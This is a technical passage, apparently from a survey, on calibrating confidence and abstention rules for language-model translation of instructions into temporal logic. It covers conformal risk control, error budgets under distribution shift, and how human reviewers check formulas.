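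| Target | Correct, two models | Formulas needing user help, two models | Correct, primary model only | Formulas needing user help, primary model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The success rates are close to their targets, and chance could easily explain the small shortfalls. With 200 test formulas and a true success rate of 95%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test is too small to distinguish a system that meets the 95% target from one that falls two points short. Ten batches of 20 should give averages in multiples of 0.5%, but most of the reported success rates are not, so they must come from a somewhat different count.

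The auxiliary model had a much clearer effect on human work. At the 99% target, it reduced the share of formulas that needed help from 36.5% to 4%, and the share of steps from 7.43% to 0.378%. The share of formulas is much higher because a single uncertain symbol is enough to interrupt the user.

In a comparison test without the conformal threshold, the auxiliary model or the user, taking GPT-4o's most frequent response at each step gave a correct formula for 87.4% of 182 tasks. At the 99% target, the full system needed a user's help with only 4% of formulas, so it must have got about 95% right without a person. Most of the improvement over 87.4% therefore seems to come from consulting a second model at uncertain steps, although the two tests used different samples of tasks. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks, leaving less for a second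 model to correct.

The number of samples also affects how often the system interrupts a user. With GPT-4o alone and a 95% target, reducing m from 10 to 5 raised the share of formulas that needed help from 30% to 58%, while the success rate stayed at about 95%. With only five responses, the frequencies measure confidence more crudely, and more symbols pass the cutoff. However, larger samples require more queries. At m = 10, a formula with 15 symbols takes at least 150, compared with one for an ordinary translation.

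At the 95% target with two models, the system never asked a user for help, yet 5.6% of its translations failed. It may have halted on some of these by itself, but Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute most mistakes to misplaced parentheses, which can leave a complete and valid formula with the wrong meaning. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3 instead of F(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3). The wrong formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step, so a robot that starts anywhere else violates it immediately.

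## Calibrated rules for accepting or withholding one formula

ConformalNL2LTL intervenes while the model is still writing the formula. A simpler system leaves the translator unchanged, scores the finished formula for doubt, and either returns or withholds it. The operator only has to choose a threshold, the highest doubt score the system will accept. The operator can do this by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a review, or by setting a limit on accepted errors and using calibration data to determine the threshold.

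### Weighing an error against a review

C. K. Chow published the cost-based rule in 1957, in work on character recognition. Suppose a wrong formula costs a company $400 on average once it is in force, and a specialist's review costs $20. If a formula is wrong with probability p, accepting it without review has an expected cost of 400p dollars. Accepting is cheaper when 400p < 20, or p < 0.05. In general, Chow's rule is to accept when

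p × (cost of an error) < cost of a review.

No other rule has a lower expected cost, provided that p is the true probability and reviewers correct every wrong formula. The threshold can also vary with the cost of a mistake. If a mistake in a constraint on wire transfers would cost $20,000, the same $20 review costs less than the expected loss whenever p exceeds 0.1%.

Most confidence scores for translations are not probabilities of error. When all five of GPT-5.2's samples for an STL constraint agreed, the agreement score put doubt at 0, but 37.5% of those translations were wrong. An operator who read the score as p would accept them all, saving $20 on each at an expected cost of $150. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performed poorly when probability estimates were far off. *Abstaining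 Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice.

The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a 5% threshold, the rule accepts a formula whether its chance of being wrong is 1% or 3%. Platt scaling might be accurate enough for this, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many wrong formulas are accepted.

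### A budget for accepted errors

Conformal risk control provides such a guarantee. The operator chooses a limit α on joint risk, the share of all constraints whose formula is both accepted and wrong. The score only has to rank formulas, so its values need not be probabilities.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction, which limits the chance that a set misses the right answer, to limit the average of other losses. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise as the rule becomes stricter. Wang and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to an accepted wrong formula and 0 to everything else. This loss meets both conditions because it is never more than 1 and a stricter threshold can only remove accepted formulas.

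Let n be the number of calibration constraints, and let N(τ) be the number of wrong calibration translations with a doubt score of τ or less. The system uses the largest threshold τ for which

(N(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The numerator includes an extra 1 because the new constraint's formula may also be wrong and accepted. With 200 calibration constraints, a 10% budget permits up to 19 accepted calibration errors, because 20/201 is just under 0.10. A 5% budget permits up to 9, and a 1% budget permits only one.

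Here is a smaller example with nine calibration translations and a budget of 30%:

| Doubt score | Translation | Errors accepted at this threshold | (Errors + 1)/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | right | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | right | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.08 | wrong | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | right | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.31 | right | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | right | 3 | 0.4 |
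| 0.70 | wrong | 4 | 0.5 |

The threshold is 0.31, the last score at which the final column is at most 0.3. The system would accept a new formula with a doubt of 0.25 and withhold one with a doubt of 0.45.

If the budget is larger than the translator's error rate, the rule may withhold nothing. Suppose 3 of 100 calibration translations are wrong. Accepting everything gives (3 + 1)/101, or 4.0%, so a budget of 5% withholds nothing. The complement of this figure is the reliability level that Mouzouni proposes for deciding whether to deploy a system at all, which is the number of correct answers divided by n + 1, here 97/101, or 96.0%. For a frontier model that gets 3 or 4% of simple business constraints wrong, the budget must therefore be perhaps 1% before withholding has any effect.

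This loss treats all errors alike, whereas Chow's rule can give a wrong wire-transfer limit more weight than a wrong greeting. Conformal risk control can do the same if the loss is the cost of each accepted error in dollars. The extra 1 in the numerator then becomes the largest possible cost. If that is $10,000 and n is 200, the correction alone is 10,000/201, or about $50 per constraint, so meeting a smaller budget requires more calibration data, even if such expensive errors are rare.

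### Why joint risk stays within the budget

Wang and colleagues prove the guarantee with a counting argument. For example, if n = 200 and α = 0.10, the threshold may let through at most 19 calibration errors. We add the new constraint to the other 200 and suppose that all 201 reference formulas are known. Each constraint then takes a turn as the new one, with the threshold set from the other 200, and we count the turns in which a wrong formula is accepted.

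Suppose the turn of constraint j ends with an accepted error. The threshold on that turn lets through at most 19 errors among the other 200 constraints, so it lets through at most 20 when j is included. Constraint j is therefore among the 20 errors with the lowest doubt scores, so at most 20 of the 201 turns can end with an accepted error. Under exchangeability, the new constraint is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the probability that the system accepts a wrong formula for it is at most 20/201, or 9.95%.

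Tied scores do not affect this argument, because the rule accepts or withholds tied formulas together. The rule also uses most of the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with independent data and few ties, the average loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 9.0% here. This bound assumes that the translator makes enough errors to use up the budget.

### Budgets that no threshold can meet

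Ties can put a small budget out of reach. Let L₀ be the number of errors among the calibration translations that share the lowest doubt score. Any threshold that accepts something must accept this whole group, so the smallest feasible budget is

(L₀ + 1)/(n + 1).

The system withholds every formula when the budget is below a minimum level. With n calibration constraints, that minimum is 1/(n + 1) even if the lowest group has no errors, so a 1% budget requires at least 99 calibration constraints.

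Wang and colleagues pooled the three difficulty tiers of STL into one calibration set of 600 constraints. With agreement alone, the floor was 27.0%, which corresponds to 161 wrong translations with full agreement. The system therefore accepted nothing at a budget of 10%. Combining agreement with back-translation broke most of the ties at full agreement and lowered the floor to 4.8%, which corresponds to 28 wrong formulas with the lowest doubt score.

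An operator can compute the floor before deployment. Wang and colleagues suggest lowering it with more calibration data, but this mainly helps when L₀ is small. If a fixed share of constraints are errors in the lowest group, L₀ grows with n. Breaking ties at random would help more. On STL, where 37.5% of that group was wrong, selecting from it at random could have achieved an acceptance rate of about 27% within the 10% budget. A score that separates right formulas from wrong ones within the group would be better still.

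### Results in three formal languages

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues calibrated the combined score separately for each difficulty tier, at six budgets from 5% to 30%. They compared the rule with a threshold on the same score that targets coverage, as ordinary conformal prediction does. The table shows joint risk at a budget of 10%, averaged over their random splits.

| Language | Conformal risk control (easy / middle / hard) | Threshold calibrated to coverage (easy / middle / hard) |
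|---|---|---|
| STL | 6.9% / 9.7% / 9.4% | 32.6% / 32.9% / 37.3% |
| LTL | nothing accepted / 7.7% / 9.8% | 56.5% / 32.9% / 27.2% |
| SpaTiaL | 3.5% / 9.5% / 8.8% | 1.6% / 5.0% / 6.1% |

Conformal risk control never exceeded any of the six budgets by more than one standard error on STL or LTL. The coverage threshold did so in 13 of 18 combinations of tier and budget in each language. Its worst case was easy LTL sentences with a 5% budget, where it accepted about 91 wrong formulas per 150 constraints. Conformal risk control withheld every formula in that case because the budget was below the floor. The same happened in three other LTL combinations and one STL combination.

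Random splitting makes the calibration and test constraints nearly exchangeable, so the theorem already predicts that joint risk will stay within the budget. The acceptance rate is more informative because no theorem guarantees it. The next table gives acceptance rates at a 10% budget, with the three tiers pooled for calibration.

| Score | STL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0% | 85.7% |
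| Back-translation | 28.0% | 74.8% |
| Combined | 34.7% | 88.9% |
| Random score (calculated) | 21% | 61% |
| Perfect score (calculated) | 63% | 94% |

The last two rows are calculated from p, the probability that a translator is wrong. A random score uses up the budget α at an acceptance rate of α/p. A perfect score ranks every right formula above every wrong one, so it accepts all the right formulas and enough wrong ones to fill the budget, for a rate of 1 − p + α. On pooled STL, where p is about 0.47, these rates are 21% and 63%, and the combined score closes about a third of the gap between them. On SpaTiaL, where p is about 0.17, it closes more than four-fifths.

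Agreement alone did worse than a random score on STL, even though its AUROC was slightly higher than back-translation's. AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct, while the acceptance rule must accept or withhold all formulas with the same score together.

Pooling the tiers can also be harmful. On pooled LTL, no score could meet the 10% budget, but calibrating each tier separately worked for the middle and hard tiers. The easy tier had many errors with low doubt scores, which probably prevented the pooled rule from accepting any formulas in the other two. Separate calibration also gives each tier its own guarantee, but leaves less data for setting each threshold.

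### One calibration set and the average over many

Like coverage, the 10% limit is an average over both calibration sets and new constraints. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes this point about conformal risk control in general. An operator usually has only one calibration set. With 200 constraints in each set and few ties, the true joint risk varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and it is above 10% for nearly half of them.

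Wang and colleagues also ran an STL test in which they calibrated thresholds at a 10% budget and then froze them. On new constraints from the same tier, joint risk was 6.1% in the easy tier, 12.5% in the middle tier and 13.7% in the hard tier. Ordinary variation between calibration sets could explain why the middle and hard tiers exceeded the budget.

A stricter guarantee limits the joint risk of the threshold actually in use with 95% probability. Under the binomial test that Quach and colleagues use for calibrated stopping, it permits fewer calibration errors. With 200 calibration constraints, the numbers are:

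| Budget | Errors allowed for a limit on average | Errors allowed for a limit with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 12 |
| 5% | 9 | 4 |
| 1% | 1 | not possible |

At a 10% budget, the stricter guarantee reduces the average joint risk to about 6.5%, so the system accepts fewer formulas. The difference shrinks with more data. With 2,000 calibration constraints, the two limits are 199 and about 177. An operator who calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for months has good reason to choose the stricter guarantee.

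Accurate translators need larger calibration sets for either guarantee. If a model gets 3.5% of constraints wrong, a set of 200 contains about seven errors. A guarantee of at most 1% error on average allows one accepted error in that set, so the threshold depends on the second-lowest doubt score among the wrong translations. To guarantee at most 1% error with 95% probability, an operator needs at least 299 calibration constraints, and more if any accepted formula is wrong.

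### Joint risk and the formulas in force

Joint risk is the share of submitted constraints for which the system accepts a wrong formula. Limiting it makes sense if each wrong formula does about the same harm. But a person looking at an accepted formula wants to know how likely that formula is to be wrong. On pooled STL, a joint risk of 10% at an acceptance rate of 34.7% means that up to 0.10/0.347, or about 29%, of accepted formulas can be wrong, compared with 47% if the system accepted every formula.

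With a better translator, the two rates are much closer. On pooled SpaTiaL, the same budget allows 11.2% of accepted formulas to be wrong. In the hardest SpaTiaL tier, withholding about 23% of formulas reduced joint risk from 30.9% to 8.8%, so about 11% of the accepted formulas were wrong.

The floor limits how much an operator can improve the STL result by choosing a smaller budget. The group with the lowest doubt score contains 28 errors and has at most about 208 members, since the system accepts that many of the 600 constraints at a 10% budget. At least 13% of the formulas in this group are therefore wrong. Looser thresholds also fail to bring the error rate down to 10%, because they let in too many additional errors. A rule that limited the error rate among accepted formulas to 10% would have to withhold everything.

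### Bounding the error rate among accepted formulas

Conformal risk control cannot limit this rate directly, because a stricter threshold can raise it. In the example with nine translations, a threshold of 0.12 accepts four formulas, one of them wrong, an error rate of 25%. Tightening the threshold to 0.08 removes a correct formula and raises the rate to 33%. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stricter threshold cannot raise the rate if the score is perfectly calibrated, but few real scores are close to perfectly calibrated.

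Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail by an arbitrary amount when the loss is not monotone. They propose fixing this by replacing the loss at each threshold with its largest value at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with a similar adjustment to the average loss.

The repair doesn't help here, because it makes the system withhold every formula. The usual loss for limiting the error rate among accepted formulas to α is 1 for an accepted wrong formula, 0 for an accepted right one and α for a withheld one. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted formulas is at most α. The strictest threshold withholds everything, so every formula has a loss of α there, and the repaired loss is therefore at least α for every formula at every threshold. The correction for the new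 constraint then always raises the average above α, so no threshold that accepts formulas meets the limit.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, keeps the original loss and measures the threshold's stability. The method picks the loosest threshold at which at most a share α of the accepted calibration formulas are wrong. It then adds an allowance that depends on how many places in the ranking the threshold moves when one constraint is left out. With 200 calibration constraints, α = 0.10 and an expected maximum shift of three places, the allowance is 2 × 0.9 × 3/201, or 2.7 percentage points.

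The paper adds this allowance directly to the error rate among accepted formulas. But its proof bounds a quantity averaged over all constraints, so the allowance should be divided by the acceptance rate. At 35% acceptance, an allowance of 2.7 points becomes almost 8. The guarantee requires exchangeability and scores without ties, and it holds on average over calibration sets. A score that ranks badly makes the threshold unstable and the allowance large.

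#### Testing thresholds in sequence

Other methods give a high-probability guarantee for the calibration set in use. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for accepting or withholding single answers. With a limit of 10% and a confidence of 95%, it works as follows:

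1. List the thresholds from strict to loose.
2. At the strictest one, count the accepted calibration formulas and the wrong ones among them.
3. Compute how likely so few errors would be if 10% of accepted formulas were wrong.
4. If that probability is at most 5%, move to the next looser threshold and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

A threshold that accepts 100 calibration formulas passes only if at most 4 are wrong, and one that accepts 200 passes only if at most 12 are wrong. The thresholds need no correction for multiple testing, because the procedure can return a bad threshold only if it passes the strictest bad one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

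The strictest thresholds accept so few formulas that they would fail certification even if every accepted formula were right. In an image-classification test with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore skipped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a threshold must accept at least 29 calibration formulas, and all of them must be right. The minimum is 59 for an error rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. If a threshold accepts 35% of formulas, reaching 299 takes more than 850 calibration constraints.

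Such methods usually assume that the calibration constraints and new constraints are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. A calibration set with many paraphrases of the same rule can violate independence, since errors on paraphrases tend to occur together.

#### Selective generation

Lee and colleagues applied this kind of guarantee to language models that answer factual questions. They counted an answer as correct if it implied the reference answer, even in different words. They aimed to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 25%, with 98% probability. The method accepted 73% of answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 32% from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The measured error rates were 16% and 7%, so the method was quite conservative, especially for the weaker model.

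The simplest version of the method met the target for both models when it used agreement among repeated samples as the score, but no threshold met the target for either model when it used the probability of the whole answer.

Labels are expensive, so Lee and colleagues also used 10,000 unlabeled questions. They used a second model to mark the answers right or wrong and added an allowance for its mistakes. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, this gave almost the same acceptance rate with three-quarters of the labels. The approach could be useful for temporal logic, where an expert must write or check a formula for each label.

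*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) adapts the idea to generated programs. Its method can only estimate whether a program is correct, so its error bound includes an allowance for wrong programs mistakenly judged correct. An LTL equivalence check is exact, so it needs no such allowance, but the reference formulas can be wrong. If 2% of the accepted calibration formulas are wrong but match a faulty reference, a measured error rate of 5% could mean a true rate as high as 7%.

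#### Sets, acceptance rates and costs

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) first decides which inputs to accept, then builds prediction sets for only those inputs. Choosing inputs with a threshold from the calibration data alone would break exchangeability, so the exact version recomputes the threshold with each new input included. Another version needs less computation because it calibrates only once, and it gives a high-probability guarantee for independent data. The exact version needs at least 9 accepted calibration items for a 10% risk limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit.

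The method meets its target by enlarging the sets, so the guarantee covers whether a set contains the right answer. In a test on photographs with ten possible labels, it accepted about the easiest 70% and kept the miss rate just under 10%, but the sets contained about 2.4 labels on average. The method could suit a system that shows a reviewer a short list of formulas, but it would not help a monitor, which needs a single formula.

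These limits on errors don't account for how useful a system is. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies three quantities at once: an upper limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, a lower limit on the acceptance rate, and a lower limit on net benefit. Net benefit is the value of accepted outputs minus the loss from abstaining on the rest, so it restores part of Chow's comparison. If each accepted formula saves $50 of specialist time and each withheld one costs $20, the system is worth running only when it accepts more than 20/70, or about 29%, of constraints. On pooled STL, the combined score would narrowly exceed this threshold, while back-translation alone would fall slightly short.

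Yu and Liu's method assumes independent data and reports failure when no threshold meets all the requirements. They tested it only on images. It certified higher acceptance rates than a simpler, standard method on one segmentation dataset, but lower rates on another. It helps most when the losses on accepted outputs vary little, so it might benefit a translator whose accepted formulas are almost all correct.

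## When new constraints differ from the calibration data

All of these guarantees require the calibration data and later constraints to be exchangeable. Without exchangeability, the system accepts and withholds formulas as before, but the limit on errors may no longer hold.

In tests by Schön and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated 2.8% of mine-rover commands but 26% of constraints with unfamiliar nesting. If an operator calibrates on 200 constraints like the rover commands, with a 5% limit on joint risk, about six translations will be wrong. The limit permits nine accepted errors, so the rule accepts everything up to the highest doubt score in the calibration set. If users then start writing nested constraints, joint risk could rise to 26%, unless the new errors have higher doubt scores than anything in that set.

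### What can change

A new domain brings new words. When English and colleagues tested GinSign, it worked fairly well on unseen domains but made frequent errors on items that people describe in many different ways. A refund agent could have the same problem if one department writes "refund" and another writes "credit note". A new domain may also need formulas that the translator cannot produce. The version that Schön and colleagues built for the mine rover can only combine patterns from a fixed catalogue. If a constraint needs any other pattern, the translator always returns a formula that is well-formed but wrong.

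Longer constraints can be harder even when every word is familiar. English and colleagues joined existing sentences and had GPT-4 mark the words that stood for propositions. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4 was right on 87 to 96% of the original sentences, 80 to 83% of those with 6 to 10 propositions, and 70 to 72% of those with 11 to 15. A much smaller model trained for the task stayed above 95% throughout, so the effect of length depends heavily on the model.

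The translator can also change while the constraints stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice exam questions. They varied only the temperature and the quantization, which is how coarsely a program rounds the model's parameters to save memory. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% when the settings were the same in calibration and use. When the settings differed, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The size of the effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage.

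Changing the sampling temperature can make a calibrated cutoff exclude the correct operator. Suppose the correct operator is U, and at temperature 1 the model gives U a probability of 0.3 and W a probability of 0.7. A calibrated cutoff of 0.25 keeps both. Temperature 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which lowers U to 0.16, so the same cutoff excludes it. A new prompt or an updated model can have a similar effect. Sundarsingh and colleagues state their guarantee only for a fixed number of samples and a fixed rule for merging similar propositions.

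Even if the sentences and the translator stay the same, users may read a phrase differently from the person who wrote the reference formulas. Suppose that person took "before a manager approves" to mean one approval per session, while the support team means one per refund. If such phrases occur in 10% of constraints and the translator follows the first reading, joint risk can rise by up to ten percentage points without any change in the translator's formulas or doubt scores.

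### ConformalNL2LTL on unfamiliar tasks

To measure the effect of a new domain, Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated ConformalNL2LTL on delivery tasks and tested it on three other kinds: communicating, such as "Send sensor data as soon as you get confirmation from agent 4"; interacting with people, such as greeting someone and answering a question; and exploring an area. The prompt listed the skills that each new task needed, but the calibration data contained no such tasks.

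| Target | Correct, delivery tasks | Correct, new tasks | Formulas needing user help, delivery tasks | Formulas needing user help, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 79.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 80.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 84.5% | 4% | 6% |

The 200 new tasks had the same proportions of easy, medium and hard formulas as the delivery tasks, with difficulty measured by the number of propositions. The drop therefore probably came from the new subject matter and phrasing, not from longer constraints.

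Failures rose by about 15 percentage points at every target, while requests for help rose by only 1.5 to 3.5 points, so most of the new failures did not lead to a request. Even if every request had come from a translation that failed, 17% of all translations at the 95% target would have failed with no request for help. At the 99% target, the figure would be 9.5%, still well over half of the failures. Some of these translations may have stopped automatically because the two models' sets had no symbol in common. Sundarsingh and colleagues do not report how many did, so the share of wrong formulas that a robot would have executed is unknown.

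They attribute most of the errors to prediction sets, from one or both models, that lacked the correct symbol. On unfamiliar tasks, GPT-4o can presumably repeat a wrong symbol as consistently as it repeats a right one on delivery tasks, and the program then adds the wrong symbol without requesting help. Raising the target from 95% to 99% recovered only five points.

### Screening out unfamiliar sentences

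Wang and colleagues add a check that runs before translation and defers sentences unlike the known ones. It has four steps:

1. A separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.
2. The program computes the new sentence's average distance to its nearest neighbours in a fixed reference set of known constraints.
3. It computes the same distance for m other known constraints and counts how many are at least as far away as the new one. The conformal p-value is that count plus one, divided by m + 1.
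4. If the p-value is below δ = 0.05, the system withholds the constraint without translating it.

With m = 50, the system defers a sentence only if at most one of the 50 known constraints is at least as far away. One such constraint gives a p-value of 2/51, or 0.039, and two give 3/51, or 0.059. The screen needs only sentences, not reference formulas. If a new constraint is exchangeable with the 50, the screen defers it with a probability of at most 5%. The screen is not guaranteed to catch constraints that differ from the 50.

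Wang and colleagues tested the screen by calibrating its threshold on one STL difficulty tier and applying it to another, with a 10% budget for joint risk.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Joint risk, no screen | Joint risk, with screen | Deferred by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| easy | middle | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| easy | hard | 8.3% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| middle | easy | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
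| middle | middle | 12.5% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| middle | hard | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| hard | easy | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
| hard | middle | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| hard | hard | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

With a threshold calibrated on the middle tier and applied to hard sentences, the screen cut joint risk from 12.3% to 7.6%. It failed to detect the reverse shift, from hard to middle-tier sentences, and joint risk stayed at 15.1%. Middle-tier sentences lie close to hard ones in the embedding, so the screen flagged few of them as unusual.

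The paper's text does not match this table. According to the text, all six shifts raised joint risk, to between 10.9% and 15.1%. In the table, two are at 6.4% and 8.3%, and only three of the six exceed the unshifted figure for the tier used in calibration. The fall from 12.3% to 7.6% is also described in the text as the largest, but two others, from 10.9% to 2.6%, are larger. Joint risk was above the 10% budget in the middle and hard tiers even without a shift, so the high figures elsewhere are weak evidence that the shifts caused them. The table does support the claim that the screen lowers joint risk when it detects unfamiliar sentences.

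The screen also defers some sentences that were translated correctly. In the four shifts that ended in the easy or hard tier, it deferred between 5.2% and 15.6% of sentences whose formulas the threshold would have accepted. Between 39% and 72% of these deferred sentences had wrong formulas, and the rest had correct ones.

All three tiers use the same placeholders, such as prop_1, so these tests do not cover new vocabulary. A change from deliveries to communication might be easier for a screen to detect, because the words differ. But an embedding may barely change when "until" replaces "after", even though the formula changes completely. The screen also cannot detect a changed translator or a user who interprets the sentences differently, because the sentences still look normal.

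### Sentences with conflicting references

The 114 sentences with conflicting references in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also limit how well any score can work. Suppose one of them appears once with the reference φ and once with ψ, and the translator returns φ both times. Only one translation is right, but any score computed from the sentence and the formula alone must be the same for both. If half of the people who write that sentence mean ψ, then φ is wrong half of the time, no matter how many samples or judges are added. At best, a score can mark the sentence as disputed, so that the system withholds both translations.

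Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, keep the competing readings instead of choosing one. One of their examples is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, produces up to 40 possible structures with scores. Fixed templates turn each structure into an STL formula, and the program merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores. Two formulas remain:

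- F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A), with a probability of 0.68. The robot has to avoid A only if it chooses C.
- F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A, with a probability of 0.32. The robot has to avoid A in either case.

A robot that drives through A and reaches B in time satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The formulas differ only in what "while avoiding A" applies to, so a system could ask the user which meaning they intended.

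The method returned one formula for each of seven unambiguous sentences and all 14 expected readings of five ambiguous ones. When Fushimi and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to list the readings, it found 11 of the 14. The demonstration is small, and the researchers chose the sentences and listed the expected readings themselves. The templates also cover only a few kinds of task and require explicit time limits.

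The parser's probabilities may be far from how often users mean each reading. For a task to reach B and then C "while avoiding A", the parser assigns a probability of only 1% to the reading in which the robot avoids A from the start. A cutoff of 5% would remove this reading, though a user could easily have meant it. An operator would need calibration data from the actual users to know how often each reading is right.

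### Remedies and the data they need

A changed translator is the easiest problem to fix, because the reference formulas are still valid. The operator can translate the same calibration constraints again, check whether the results are equivalent to the reference formulas and set a new threshold. This takes computing time but no expert work. If a system switches between settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each one separately and using the largest threshold, which keeps coverage at the target under all of them. A rule that accepts or withholds one formula would use the strictest threshold instead.

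A new domain or a new group of users requires new reference formulas that reflect what those users mean. Limiting average joint risk to 1% takes at least 99 formulas, but detecting a serious problem takes fewer. Suppose an operator with a 95% success target checks 50 translations from the new domain and recalibrates if six or more are wrong. A drop to 79.5%, like the one in the ConformalNL2LTL test, would trigger recalibration about 95% of the time. A system that still met its target would trigger it at most 4% of the time.

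*Weighted methods* help when the new constraints are a different mix of familiar kinds. They give each calibration constraint a weight equal to its kind's share of the new constraints divided by that kind's share of the calibration data. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 version by Tibshirani and colleagues.

Suppose the calibration set has 160 short constraints and 40 long ones, and a threshold accepts four errors in each group. The usual calculation gives (8 + 1)/201, or 4.5%, within a 5% budget. If 80% of new constraints are long, each long constraint has a weight of 4 and each short one a weight of 0.25. The weighted errors then total 17, and the weights total 200. For a new long constraint, the calculation gives (17 + 4)/204, or 10.3%, so the operator needs a stricter threshold.

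Reweighting the calibration data requires no new reference formulas, only enough new sentences to estimate the weights. But the weighted data are only about as informative as 62 equally weighted constraints. The method also assumes that the correct formula for a given sentence has not changed, and it cannot help with kinds of constraints that are missing from the calibration data.

If the mix of domains is unknown, a classifier can estimate which domain each input comes from, as in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025). Using this method for translation would require reference formulas from every domain, and the guarantee depends on how well calibrated the classifier is.

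*Robust methods* need no data from the new domain. The operator chooses how far the new distribution may be from the calibration distribution, and the guarantee holds for every distribution within that distance. Sundarsingh and colleagues leave these methods for future work. In a simple version, if a shift changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε, joint risk rises by at most ε. To keep joint risk within 10% when ε is 4%, an operator would calibrate at 6%. Without new data, however, the operator has to guess ε, and a large shift can take up all the allowed risk. ConformalNL2LTL's success rate fell by about 15 points at the 95% target. This version could not guarantee 95% after such a shift, because it would have to calibrate for a success rate of 110%.

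*Online methods* adjust the threshold after every constraint. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on abstention under distribution shift, cites one called adaptive conformal inference. With a 10% limit on joint risk, this kind of method could lower the threshold by 0.018 after each accepted error and raise it by 0.002 after any other outcome, so one accepted error offsets nine other outcomes. If the threshold starts at 0.1 and doubt scores are never negative, the system can accept at most 55 wrong formulas among the first 500 constraints, or 11%, however the constraints change.

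This rule works only if the operator finds out soon after each acceptance whether the formula was wrong. Complaints are a poor substitute, because few people notice a formula that is too weak. The rule would count the unnoticed error as a success and loosen the threshold. Someone therefore has to compare the accepted formulas with what their users meant.

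## What human reviewers of formulas catch and miss

The acceptance rules and ConformalNL2LTL all pass doubtful cases to a person. The guarantee that Sundarsingh and colleagues prove assumes that this person picks the right symbol whenever it is on the list. Experiments give little support for that assumption, since people often approve wrong formulas, though some ways of asking work better than others.

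Suppose a translator returns ¬r U a for the refund constraint, and the company meant ¬r W a. An operator could ask a reviewer about it in four ways:

| What the reviewer sees | Question |
|---|---|
| The formula | Does ¬r U a mean "Do not issue a refund before a manager approves"? |
| A back-translation | "The agent issues no refund until a manager approves, and a manager must eventually approve." Is that what you meant? |
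| A choice of candidates | Which is right, ¬r U a or ¬r W a? |
| A sequence of events | A customer asks about opening hours, and the session ends with no refund and no approval. Is that acceptable? |

### Reading long formulas

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check STL specifications for a robot game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 specifications, each with a map, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

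On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

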